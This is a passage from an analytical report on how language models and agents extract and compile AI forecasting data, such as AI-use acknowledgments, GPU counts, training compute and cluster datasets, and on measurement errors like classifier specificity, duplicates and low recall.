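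In a test on simulated papers, the method was accurate to within 2 percentage points. But the simulation can't show how often the marker words would have appeared in real papers without ChatGPT. The researchers also warn that the estimate may become less accurate as people pick up the style of AI text or deliberately avoid the marker words.

If the 89% is roughly right and biology preprints are similar, the 17% that acknowledge language models represent only about one in five users. Use at that level has little room to grow, so any large rise in acknowledgments in later counts would mostly reflect more disclosure.

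This also affects the comparison with AlphaFold. A biologist who uses a predicted protein structure normally has to name the tool, because the result depends on it, but can leave out a chatbot that improved the wording. Similar shares of acknowledgments could therefore correspond to very different levels of use.

The set of papers is also changing. The Insider reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. The head of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers. If these authors use AI more than others, the share of papers with AI help is higher than the share of researchers who use it. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month. The share of papers that acknowledge using AI could therefore fall without anyone using it less.

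### Why high accuracy can be misleading

When a category is rare, a program can be highly accurate without ever detecting it. If 4% of the April preprints acknowledged AI, a program that answered "no" for all of them would be 96% accurate.

The same problem affects comparisons between two programs. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a study of AI-written text on the web, with 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran two detectors on 62,370 of the pages, and the detectors agreed on 96%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61:

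kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Solving this for chance agreement gives about 90%, which is how often the two detectors would have agreed if they had flagged the same shares of pages at random. Some of the largest differences were on pages from before ChatGPT, when AI-written text was rare, and most positive results on those pages are probably false.

To judge a classifier, a forecaster needs to know both its sensitivity, also called recall, and its specificity, the share of papers outside the category that it correctly leaves out.

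### Correcting a misclassified share

The observed share contains the papers that the program correctly put in the category and those it put there by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If Epoch AI's program for counting acknowledgments had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, correcting for these errors would change the observed 4% in April to 0.02 / 0.88, or 2.3%, and the 25% in August to 0.23 / 0.88, or 26.1%. The rise would then be more than elevenfold instead of sixfold. These rates are invented for illustration.

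The correction matters more in April because fewer papers acknowledged AI. Out of 1,000 April papers, about 23 would acknowledge AI, and the program would find 20 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 20 of the other 977, so half of its 40 positive results would be false. In August it would correctly flag 235 papers and wrongly flag only about 15.

The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the specificity. All the error rates are again invented.

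| Specificity | Corrected share, April | Corrected share, August | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% | 27.8% | 6.3-fold |
| 99% | 3.4% | 27.0% | 8-fold |
| 98% | 2.3% | 26.1% | 11.5-fold |
| 97% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 22-fold |

Changing the sensitivity would raise or lower both shares by the same factor and leave the growth unchanged. Knowing the specificity is therefore more important for measuring growth from a low starting point. Apart from sampling error, the April figure also implies that the program's specificity that month was at least 96%, since a lower value would make the corrected share negative.

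This assumes that both rates stay constant, but sensitivity could rise if authors start putting acknowledgments under a separate heading, where they are easier to find. If sensitivity was 60% in April and 90% in August, with specificity at 98%, the true April share was 3.4% and the growth was 7.6-fold. A forecaster therefore needs labelled papers from both ends of the period.

Epoch AI reports a single overall error rate for its number-format study, but this correction needs the sensitivity and specificity for each format. Confusing FP16 with BF16 affects the curves for both formats. A 4% error rate hardly matters for a format that most models use, but it could be as large as the entire share of a format that has just appeared.

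Specificity is easy to measure on papers written before a practice existed, because any positive result is false. The AI-text detector maker unslop (2026) set its detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022 as AI-written. It reports a sensitivity of 85%. In the latest complete quarter of its data, the detector flagged about 32% of new arXiv papers, or 37% after correction with the formula.

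Sensitivity is harder to measure because it can vary between fields. The detector flagged only 0.7% of mathematics papers in the year to July 2026, and correcting this with the general sensitivity of 85% gives 0.4%. Yet in De Bie's sample from September, 35% of papers reported using AI for the mathematics. Part of the gap arises because an author can find a proof with AI and then write the paper without AI. But unslop warns that its detector may also miss AI-written mathematics papers, because they contain little prose once the program removes the equations. If so, the formula needs a separate sensitivity for mathematics, and measuring it would require a set of mathematics papers known to have been written with AI.

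## 2025 and 2026: GPU counts and training compute read from papers

Besides the number format, the hardware formula for estimating compute needs the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time, which papers often mention in passing or leave to an appendix. Two teams had language models collect such details from thousands of papers. The better models extracted GPU names and counts fairly well where papers gave them. But many papers omitted them, and the share that included them rose so quickly that a dataset could show growth that never happened.

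### Reading the hardware of 13,921 papers

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that papers using more computing power attract only slightly more citations. They studied 13,921 papers from the main tracks of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three conferences on language processing, between 2020 and 2025.

A program converts each PDF to text and removes the introduction and related work sections, which often describe other people's hardware. It splits the rest into 3,000-character chunks that overlap by 300 characters, so that a GPU's name and count are less likely to end up in different chunks. A language model then lists the hardware in each chunk, and the program merges duplicates and stores the passage each entry came from.

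The model should record only hardware that the authors used in their own experiments, and it must not guess a missing count. The annotation guidelines describe several kinds of passage that could mislead a reader:

| What the passage mentions | Correct record |
|---|---|
| Training on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each | A100 80 GB, count 8 |
| Experiments on A100 GPUs | A100, count left empty |
| Experiments on "GPU servers" | Nothing that can be matched to a chip |
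| 1,024 chips that another team used | Nothing |
| GPT-4o, Claude or a software library | Nothing, because these aren't hardware |

To choose an AI model, Chen and colleagues labelled 400 papers by hand and ran each of four candidates on them five times. In the table, "name" means that the GPU model is correct, and "name and count" means that the GPU model and the number of GPUs are both correct.

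| Model | F1, name | Precision, name and count | Recall, name and count | F1, name and count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.933 | 0.865 | 0.894 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.930 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.802 | 0.832 |

Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek after weighing accuracy against cost for a corpus of about 274 million input tokens, although Gemini was marginally better at the full task.

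They don't report how often each kind of passage misled the models, but the scores give some idea of what went wrong. GPT-4o mini mostly failed by missing GPU names, about 16% of them. GPT-5.4 mini missed only 7%, but about 9% of the GPUs it named correctly had the wrong count, compared with 5% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 mini was therefore only slightly better than GPT-4o mini on complete records.

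### Why the human agreement rate is not a benchmark for the model

Two people independently read 120 of the 400 papers. They agreed on the GPU model in 109 papers (90.83%) and on the GPU count in 105 (87.50%). The 87.50% is close to DeepSeek's 0.879, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek extracts data as accurately as a person.

However, the agreement rates measure the name and the count separately, while the model's score gives credit only when both are right. The agreement rates also appear to count papers, so two readers who both found no GPU may have counted as agreeing. F1 counts individual GPU entries and gives no credit for a correct empty answer.

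Agreement also compares two fallible readers with each other, whereas F1 compares the model's answers with the final labels. Chen and colleagues settled those labels for these 120 papers by going back to the text. If one reader was right in each of the 15 disagreements about counts, the two readers averaged 93.75% accuracy. A fair comparison would score each reader's first answers against the final labels, using the same F1 as for the models.

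The test set came mainly from EMNLP 2025 papers whose authors had stated on a checklist that they reported their computing resources. The scores are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on papers from 2020, and they may overstate precision on papers that don't describe any hardware. If DeepSeek misses more GPUs in older papers, its errors account for part of the apparent improvement in reporting.

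### How better reporting can look like growth

The share of papers that named an identifiable GPU rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The share that also gave a count rose faster, from about 15% to 49%. Among papers that named a GPU, the share that gave no count therefore fell from about half to about 14%.

Chen and colleagues built two samples from these papers. The strict sample has the 5,360 papers with both a name and a count. The larger sample has all 6,900 papers with a name, and they set any missing count to one. They describe this as a conservative lower bound, which is reasonable for a single paper, but it lowers the estimates for early years much more than for late ones.

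Suppose that every paper in 2020 and 2025 used four GPUs of the same type. In the larger sample, half of the 2020 papers would be recorded with four GPUs and half with the assumed value of one. Their geometric mean, which a trend line on a logarithmic scale follows, would be 2. In 2025 it would be 3.3, because few papers would still have the assumed value. The dataset would show 65% growth in five years even though the number of GPUs used per paper had not changed.

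The median can be distorted more. About half of the 2020 papers were set to one GPU and some others truly used one, so the median for that year is almost certainly one.

The study's main trend is growth in "capacity", which Chen and colleagues calculate for each paper by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's peak 16-bit speed and keeping the largest configuration. Median capacity rose from about 91 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, almost 14-fold. But they don't say which sample these medians come from.

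Several clues suggest that the yearly medians come from the larger one. Chen and colleagues say they use it for descriptive analyses, which would include yearly medians. They also say the medians cover papers with "quantifiable" configurations, a word they use for another analysis that included the assumed counts. Finally, the 2020 median of 91 TFLOP/s is suspiciously low. It is less than the peak speed of a single Nvidia V100, the most common chip that year, and about half of the 2020 papers with a count had three or more GPUs.

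The study's medians for all years together suggest the opposite. It gives 624 TFLOP/s in one place and 455 TFLOP/s for the strict sample in another. If the 624 figure came from the larger sample, it should be below 455, because papers with an assumed single GPU lower the median. The data are public, so a forecaster can recalculate the yearly medians with and without the assumed counts.

The published medians imply that capacity grew 69% a year from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 median is equivalent to four A100 GPUs. If the median paper in 2020 really used two V100s, or 250 TFLOP/s, capacity grew fivefold over the period, or 38% a year.

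Leaving out the assumed counts wouldn't remove all reporting bias, because the papers that gave a count in 2020 may have been unusual. Chen and colleagues found that industry involvement and various kinds of collaboration added almost nothing to predictions of which papers reported their hardware, after accounting for year, conference and topic. But their test can't show whether authors with large clusters were more willing to give a count, because the count is unknown for papers that didn't report it.

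The program also defaults to a standard version of the chip when a paper lists only "V100" or "A100". The V100 comes with 16 or 32 GB of memory, so a default of 16 GB would understate memory in the early years, when the V100 was most common. Such a default could account for part of the study's reported growth in the median paper's largest GPU memory, from about 16 GB to almost 48 GB.

Even a perfect GPU count would not give training compute, because eight GPUs can run for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs and found some indication of actual use, such as running time or the number of runs, in only 92 of the extracted passages. These indications were too varied to convert into a common unit.

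### What the authors said they had used

A GPU count can be missing from extracted data because the paper omits it or because the model overlooked it. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two cases by asking authors in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They used GPT-4o mini to read 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models, mostly from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. For 312 papers, they also collected answers from the first authors and had two researchers read the PDFs without seeing the model's output.

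| Detail | Papers whose authors supplied it | Papers in which readers found it | Papers from which GPT-4o mini extracted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 116 |
| GPU type | 292 | 141 | about 151 |
| GPU hours | 281 | 249 | about 32 |

The last two values in the right-hand column follow from the missing rates that Hao and colleagues report, 48.3% and 88.6%.

The model gave a GPU count for 172 fewer papers than the authors did. In 116 of those cases the count was not in the paper, and in the other 56 the model missed it. This breakdown assumes that the model made up none of its counts, which is doubtful because it gave a GPU type for about ten more papers than the readers did. Either the model made up some of those types or the readers missed them.

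GPT-4o mini thus found at most two thirds of the counts that people could find. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same model got both the name and count right for 80% of the GPUs. The papers and scoring differ, but the prompts probably contributed to the gap too. Chen and colleagues asked only about hardware, whereas Hao and colleagues' prompt had 18 questions, including ones on the research topic, funding and storage.

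The wording of that prompt may also explain the poor result for GPU hours. They were requested under the heading "Inference time", which normally means the time a trained model takes to answer, but the instruction that followed was to find a passage about GPU time.

The list of options for the question about GPU types didn't include the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. A model that kept to the list couldn't answer correctly for the newest papers that used it, much as TDMS-IE couldn't for new benchmarks. Hao and colleagues ran the extraction ten times and took the majority answer, which reduces random mistakes but not mistakes caused by a missing option.

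The model found a GPU count in only 16.51% of all the papers and a GPU type in 24.22%. The true shares are probably higher, since the model missed many counts in the survey papers.

A GPU count copied correctly from a paper can still differ from what the paper's authors remember. Hao and colleagues could compare the two numbers for 140 papers. The papers' authors reported more GPUs than the paper did in 65 cases, fewer in 21 and the same number in 54. Some had run experiments that they left out of the paper, and others had used several clusters but described only the main one. The authors' number is better for estimating the total compute used in a research project, but the paper's may be better for estimating the compute that went into one model.

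Among papers with usable data, the median was 4 GPUs and the mean 46, with a standard deviation of 933. A single paper with about 30,000 GPUs could produce that spread and would account for more than half of the mean. Such an entry could be real, or the model could have extracted GPU hours instead of a GPU count. A forecaster should check the largest values by hand before using an average.

Hao and colleagues found that GPU use stayed steady from 2022 to 2024, with most projects using one to eight GPUs. This is compatible with the rising capacity that Chen and colleagues found, because newer chips are faster. But the steady GPU use suggests that the typical researcher's hardware is a poor guide to the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year. Only 13.3% of the papers focused on pretraining, the main and most expensive phase of training. The rest mostly adapted or ran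 existing models.

### ImageGPT: one sentence, several ways to go wrong

To get from hardware to training compute, a model has to choose several inputs and combine them. Epoch AI gives an example in its documentation, using the largest version of ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI's announcement says that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the number of V100 GPUs multiplied by the number of days. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 TFLOP/s, and 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds:

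2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The table shows how far one wrong step would move the result. The last column assumes fivefold growth a year.

| Mistake | Result in FLOP | Error | Shift along the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading V100-days as V100-hours | 3.4 × 10^20 | 24 times too low | 24 months |
| Using the 32-bit peak speed | 1.0 × 10^21 | about 8 times too low | 15 months |
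| Leaving out utilisation | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 times too high | 9 months |
| Assuming 50% utilisation, not 30% | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.7 times too high | 4 months |

All four results look plausible on their own. Checking the announcement would reveal the first mistake but not the second, because the announcement doesn't give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a major company had trained the model in 2020. If that guess is wrong, Epoch AI's figure is about eight times too high.

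Guessing the number format from the date can distort a compute trend as well as an adoption curve. Epoch AI notes that models trained before 2019 typically used 32-bit arithmetic. If a program treated this as a fixed rule, its compute estimates for V100 models with no stated format would be about eight times higher from January 2019 onwards for the same number of GPU hours, creating an artificial jump in the trend line.

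### Wrong speeds and wrong parameter counts

An AI model extracting data can pick the wrong peak speed even when the number format is known. For recent chips, manufacturers list a "dense" speed and a "sparse" speed, which is usually twice as high. The chip reaches the sparse speed only if it can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't have this pattern, so the formula needs the dense speed. For the A100 with 16-bit numbers, the dense speed is 312 TFLOP/s, and using the sparse speed of 624 TFLOP/s would double the compute estimate.

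*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how easily these values get mixed up. It estimates the emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, many of which had incomplete information. As an example of chip speed, it gives 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 in TF32, a format Nvidia introduced as a faster alternative to FP32. But the A100 reaches that speed in TF32 only with sparsity, and its dense speed is 156 TFLOP/s.

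The mistake may be only in the label, since 312 is right for 16-bit training. If the models did train in TF32, the formula would give half their true training time and energy use. In large datasets, chip speeds come from a shared table, so one wrong entry affects every model trained on that chip.

Estimating compute by counting operations doesn't require chip speeds, but it does require the right parameter count. For a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, using the total count makes the estimate ten times too high. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about multilingual training data, lists the compute of 12 models next to a column headed "Total parameters", but according to the note below the table, the number used for mixture-of-experts models is the active count. A program that read only the header could store an active count as a total.

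Even in a dense model, some parameters are hardly used in the calculation. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer estimate of the training compute for the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, with the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 38% more. The difference comes almost entirely from the embeddings, which the model looks up without multiplying. They make up over a quarter of this small model's parameters, but a much smaller share in most large models.

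### Mistaking fine-tuning for full training

The largest errors arise when a paper describes only the last stage of training. If a team fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for one day on eight A100 GPUs at 40% utilisation, the run takes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. According to *UberWeb*, training the original model took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A program that calculated the new model's training compute only from the hardware in the team's paper would give a value about 20,000 times too low.

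Epoch AI prevents this by recording fine-tuning compute in its own column and including the original model's compute in the total. An extractor has to do the same, so it must detect when a model was fine-tuned from an existing one and find the existing model's compute in another document.

Training compute is calculated differently for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying out answers and receiving scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a method that generates several answers to each prompt. The model being trained generates the answers in one forward pass, and a reference model evaluates them in another. Each forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each generated token, and the training step takes about 6, as in ordinary training, so the total is about 10.

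The usual factor of 6 would therefore make the estimate 40% too low. Miscounting the answers per prompt can cause a larger error. If the method generates 16 answers and the program counts only one, the estimate leaves out more than 90% of the compute.

### No direct test of compute estimates

A search found no published tests of how well language models estimate training compute. The closest evidence is indirect. Chen and colleagues tested the chip name and count, and Epoch AI tested the number format. For training time, the only evidence is a poor result that Hao and colleagues got with a small model and a confusing prompt. None of these studies tested whether a model can tell that a paper describes fine-tuning, choose a sensible utilisation rate or avoid mixing up dense and sparse speeds.

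Data for such a test already exist. Many of the compute values in Epoch AI's database come with notes on how they were calculated. For *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) assembled another set of 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021, with compute estimated from the papers using a procedure published by Sevilla and colleagues. A tester could give a language model the same documents and compare its estimates with the existing ones.

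The human values are also estimates, and some depend on guesses, such as the number format for ImageGPT, so a different answer from the model wouldn't always mean the model was wrong.

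## 2025 and 2026: automated search and agents that compile whole datasets

The programs that extracted GPU counts worked through a fixed set of papers. There is no such set for a dataset of all large AI models or computing clusters, so someone has to find the documents and decide which ones belong. By 2025, programs were doing part of this work. Some run a search engine and a language model in a fixed order, while others are agents that choose their own next step. Both kinds can miss most of the existing models or clusters even when most of the entries they return are correct.

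### Finding models and clusters

Epoch AI runs a weekly automated search through Google's Search API to find new models for its database, and staff add others they find themselves. Major models should enter the database within two weeks of release, while the rest enter periodically during literature reviews. The newest records therefore lean towards well-known models, which affects estimates of the trend in typical models more than estimates of the trend in the largest ones.

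Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, describe the search behind Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips on one site. They included a cluster if it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest one operating when it opened. To find candidates, they searched for nine phrases, such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", in every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. This could return up to 160 results per window, or about 30,000 in total. They also searched by country for each year.

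GPT-4o read each page and listed the clusters it mentioned, with the number and type of chips. If a cluster had no name, the team instructed the model to give any identifying details instead. After merging repeated names, the team had about 2,500 possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, then gathered more sources on each one.

People made the final decisions after looking up each candidate's chips, opening date, performance, owner and location. Epoch AI staff rechecked more than 500 entries, mainly very large clusters, Chinese ones and outliers. With additions from other sources, such as the Top500 list of supercomputers, the dataset reached 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues analyzed 470 of them. They dropped 99 that mostly fell below the size threshold, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might span several sites, 15 based on uncertain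 reports and 113 that were only planned.

### What the cluster search missed

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the computing power in all such clusters as of early 2025. One of their comparisons sets the 1.2 million chips in the dataset against the 9.6 to 13.1 million that manufacturers had produced, which gives 9% to 13%. Another uses public claims about how many chips each company owned at the end of 2024:

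| Company | Chips reported | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 | 118,000 | 14% to 25% |
| Google (Nvidia H100s only) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. Pilz and colleagues report 22.8% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, but that figure doesn't match their own counts.

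Much of the gap comes from what companies choose to publish. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers, who have reasons to advertise a new cluster. Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, internally, and the dataset has less than 4% of them. The search phrases may also have contributed slightly, because three included the names of Nvidia chips and none included TPUs.

The dataset includes about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, but 10% to 20% of China's total computing power as estimated by IDC, a market research firm. Chinese announcements often give a cluster's performance without its chip type, so those clusters count only towards the total. In the dataset, China's share of world computing power rose to about 40% in early 2022 and fell to 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the rise was real or an effect of low coverage.

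The downloadable data has even less detail on China. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the public version hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their values to one significant figure, so an entry of 10,000 chips could mean anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000.

Checking the entries can't reveal gaps like these, because precision concerns only what a search returned. If 2,000 clusters exist and a search returns 200 real ones and no false ones, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Measuring recall requires an outside estimate of the total, such as one based on chip production. Even that estimate doesn't show whether a cluster is missing because its owner never announced it, the search didn't find the page, or GPT-4o overlooked the name.

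The largest clusters are easier to find. The dataset has a matching cluster for about half of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, though official sources confirm the match for only a third. The dataset is therefore probably better for estimating the trend in leading clusters than for estimating the world's total computing power.

### How an agent compiles a table

Suppose a forecaster asks an agent for every language model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with its developer, release date and parameter count. The agent first plans its search. It could check each model on an existing list or search developer by developer. It then sends queries, chooses which results to open and extracts the values. Next, it merges rows that describe the same model and searches again to fill empty cells. It stops when it judges the table complete or reaches its step limit.

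Any of these decisions can leave the dataset missing rows. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often failed to divide a broad question into enough searches, and gave up when a search returned nothing useful. Dividing the work among several agents helped. With Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the number of searches per task from 8 to 28 and the F1 for individual table cells from 57.9% to 62.2%.

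An agent can also find the right document and never open it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tested two search setups, called raw and keyword search, on 540 questions that each depended on a particular paper:

| Outcome | Raw search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, paper never in the results | 61.7% | 11.9% |
| Wrong answer, paper in the results but not opened | 12.4% | 51.3% |
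| Wrong answer although the agent tried to open the paper | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| Correct answer | 17.8% | 24.6% |

Keyword search returned the right paper far more often, but the share of correct answers rose by only 7 percentage points. In 277 cases, the agent answered wrongly without opening the paper. In 143 of these, it had filled its context, the amount of text it can process at once. In another 110, it stopped before reaching that limit.

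People also find it hard to know when to stop searching. *Deep Research Bench* (2025) gives the example of listing pathogen leaks from laboratories, where nobody knows the true total. Bosse, Evans and colleagues wrote the paper at FutureSearch, which sells research and forecasts made with AI. In some of the benchmark's tasks, the agent must also decide what to include, as when it compiles a table of prices for the "current top" language models.

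### Web collection with a person in the loop

*LLM-Based Web Data Collection for Research Dataset Creation* (Berkane, Charpignon and Majumder, 2025) describes a system built at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School that leaves more of these choices to the user. The user describes the dataset and supplies a list of values, such as countries and years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes search templates, and the program fills them with every combination of the values. It then collects the Google results, drops pages whose titles seem irrelevant and follows promising links from the rest.

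Claude extracts the data points, each with a short quotation from the page. The program deletes any data point whose quotation isn't in the page's text, and Claude flags suspicious values for the user to check. The user can edit the search templates and the list of fields along the way.

The researchers tested the system on downloads of COVID-19 contact tracing apps in five US states, climate disasters in Haiti and Cameroon, and police misconduct in Tennessee. They compared it with commercial products, the best of which was ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report:

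| Task | ChatGPT precision | ChatGPT recall | New system's precision | New system's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads | 100% | 29.2% | 92.3% | 75.0% |
| Climate disasters | 88.9% | 30.2% | 75.0% | 73.6% |
| Police misconduct | 100% | 30.9% | 93.5% | 78.2% |

On two of the tasks, everything ChatGPT returned was correct, but it missed about 70% of the known data points. The true recall of both systems is probably lower than measured, because the reference sets, of 48 to 55 data points each, contain only what the tested systems and a manual search found. The new system's scores are also realistic only if the user is careful, because a flagged error counted as correct if a person could easily fix it.

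A public health researcher who tried the system on the app task reached a recall of 61% and a precision of 84%. The researcher spent about 48 minutes on the task, 31 of them cleaning the data by hand. In the main tests, the system cost 13 to 14 cents per data point, not counting the user's time.

### Search results that favour the recent and the famous

For forecasters, the most useful part of Berkane and colleagues' system may be how it handles dates. Google tends to rank recently updated pages higher, so a single search over ten years returns few old ones. On the police task, which covered 2015 to 2024, a basic version of the system found 14.5% of the known cases. When the researchers split the search into periods of at most a year, it found 78.2%. Pilz and colleagues' 12-day windows work the same way. Without such a split, a dataset may show growth only because older documents were harder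 to find.

The search location also affects the results. When the program searched as if from Haiti or Cameroon, its F1 for climate disasters rose from 66.0% to 70.5%, because Google returned more local sources. An English-language search from the United States could similarly miss Chinese AI models that received little foreign coverage.

Google also ranks pages partly by their site's authority, which favours subjects that large sites cover. Berkane and colleagues' system found more duplicates for major events, so a famous event can fill many results while a minor one doesn't appear. An agent that stops after a few pages of results will tend to collect well-known models. It could find most of the models people discuss but still have low recall across all existing models.

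### Correct cells and correct tables

An agent can get most cells right and still almost never produce a table without errors. If each cell has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a row of six cells is fully correct 74% of the time, and a table of 20 such rows is fully correct 0.2% of the time. To get half of such tables fully correct, the agent would need 99.4% accuracy per cell.

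Wong and colleagues tested AI systems on 200 tasks in English and Chinese that involve compiling facts into tables. Most of the tasks require hundreds or thousands of facts. The best system they tested in 2025, which used several agents running OpenAI's o3, completed 5.1% of the tables without an error. Ten people attempted 20 of the tasks, working alone with any tools they liked, and completed 20% of the tables without an error.

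A newer system, *SearchOS-V1* (2026), has several agents work together and does much better on the same benchmark. The table gives F1 for single cells and for complete rows:

| System | Cells | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, one agent (2025) | 52.6% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | 62.2% | 38.5% |
| *SearchOS-V1* (2026) | 80.3% | 56.5% |
| One person (2025, 20 tasks only) | 82.4% | 69.2% |

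The new system comes close to a single person on cells but not on rows. Its precision for cells (83.9%) is still slightly higher than its recall (79.7%). The row score is much higher than it would be if errors fell at random, since six cells at 80% each would all be right only 26% of the time. Errors therefore seem to cluster in certain rows, so when one value is wrong, the rest of its row is worth checking.

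*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), another benchmark, found that agents had the same trouble with complete rows. It tested 20 agents on 228 tables about Korean subjects, such as the winners of regional elections, with one attempt per table. The agents were much better at finding the right rows than at filling them in. In one case, F1 was 92.8% for the set of rows but only 53.7% for completely correct rows.

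More searching and more spending did not close that gap. Cells with free text failed most often, while dates and names were usually right. That is encouraging for trend data, which are mostly dates, names and numbers. But accuracy fell steadily as tables got wider or were laid out as grids, such as every province in each of two elections. A table of many models on many benchmarks is also a grid. Some failures may also come from the scoring, which compares free text by its wording, or from the answer tables, which another agent compiled.

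These benchmarks use the same names for different measures, which can mislead anyone who compares them. In WideSearch, item F1 covers every cell, but in Ko-WideSearch it covers only the names that identify the rows. The 92.8% in Jeong's test is therefore not evidence that the agent filled in cells better than SearchOS-V1. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) and *Table-as-Search* (2026) use column F1 to measure how well an agent finds the right entities, whereas Jeong uses it for the cells beside them.

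A few wrong cells can be acceptable in the data for a trend line, so the low scores for complete rows and tables mainly mean that a forecaster has to check an agent's table before using it.

### Duplicates and repeated rumours

News reports may refer to one cluster by its owner, its location or a project name, and a program that compares names will count it several times. Pilz and colleagues marked an entry as a possible duplicate if they thought the chance was above 25%. They marked 92 entries, or 13% of those that met the definition. Some of these are probably separate clusters, so leaving them all out would also remove real data.

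Two records for the same cluster can both be correct. Epoch AI creates a new record when an upgrade adds more than 20% to a cluster's performance or replaces most of its chips, and links it to the old one. A program that merged the two records would lose a point on the trend line, and one that added them together would count the same chips twice.

Repeated claims are harder to spot because they look like confirmation. If five pages each independently have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.03%. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is still 20%. Some of Bosse and colleagues' tasks require the agent to trace a claim to its original source, and others require it to judge whether sources agree independently or repeat one another.

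The appendix to Pilz and colleagues' paper, for example, gives two different figures for the coverage of Amazon's cloud company, AWS. A summary of limitations gives 10%, which Epoch AI's documentation repeats, but a detailed table later in the appendix gives 0%. The higher figure may include clusters with an unknown chip type, which the table leaves out. An agent that read only the summary and the documentation would see two sources that agree and miss the discrepancy.

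An agent that looks up training compute can make a similar mistake if it counts Our World in Data and Epoch AI as independent sources. Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's estimates, so matching figures on the two sites show only that the number was copied correctly.

Asking for a quotation doesn't help when the source is wrong. Berkane and colleagues' system recorded several earthquakes in Cameroon because a website had wrongly placed them there. The quotations matched the page, and the quality check didn't flag them, so the researchers found the mistake only through manual review.

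### Values recalled instead of read

A language model may also fill a cell from memory. Many web pages give GPT-3's parameter count, so a model can state it without opening a source. The value may be right, but it has no provenance (a stored link or passage showing where it came from). It may also be out of date, for example if analysts have since revised an estimate. Models remember famous subjects best, so the parts of an agent's table that look most complete could be the ones that relied least on documents.

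Benchmark designers try to keep memory from inflating scores. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer completely without searching. Jeong applied a similar test to individual cells, since a model may know the members of a set but not their details. Bosse and colleagues ran every task a second time without tools to measure how well a model does from memory or guesswork.

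They also built about a quarter of their 89 tasks from research already on the web, including Epoch AI's data on models, and blocked access to the original so that an agent couldn't copy the finished answer. A forecaster using an agent to check Epoch AI's database independently would also have to block the database and the sites that republish it.

Berkane and colleagues' quotation check catches some invented values. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it removed one false data point on one of the three tasks. With GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, it removed 8.5% to 12.2% of the data points. But the check only tests whether the quotation is on the page, so a model could pass it by quoting a real sentence about GPT-3 and attaching a parameter count from its training data.

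### How forecasters have used these tools

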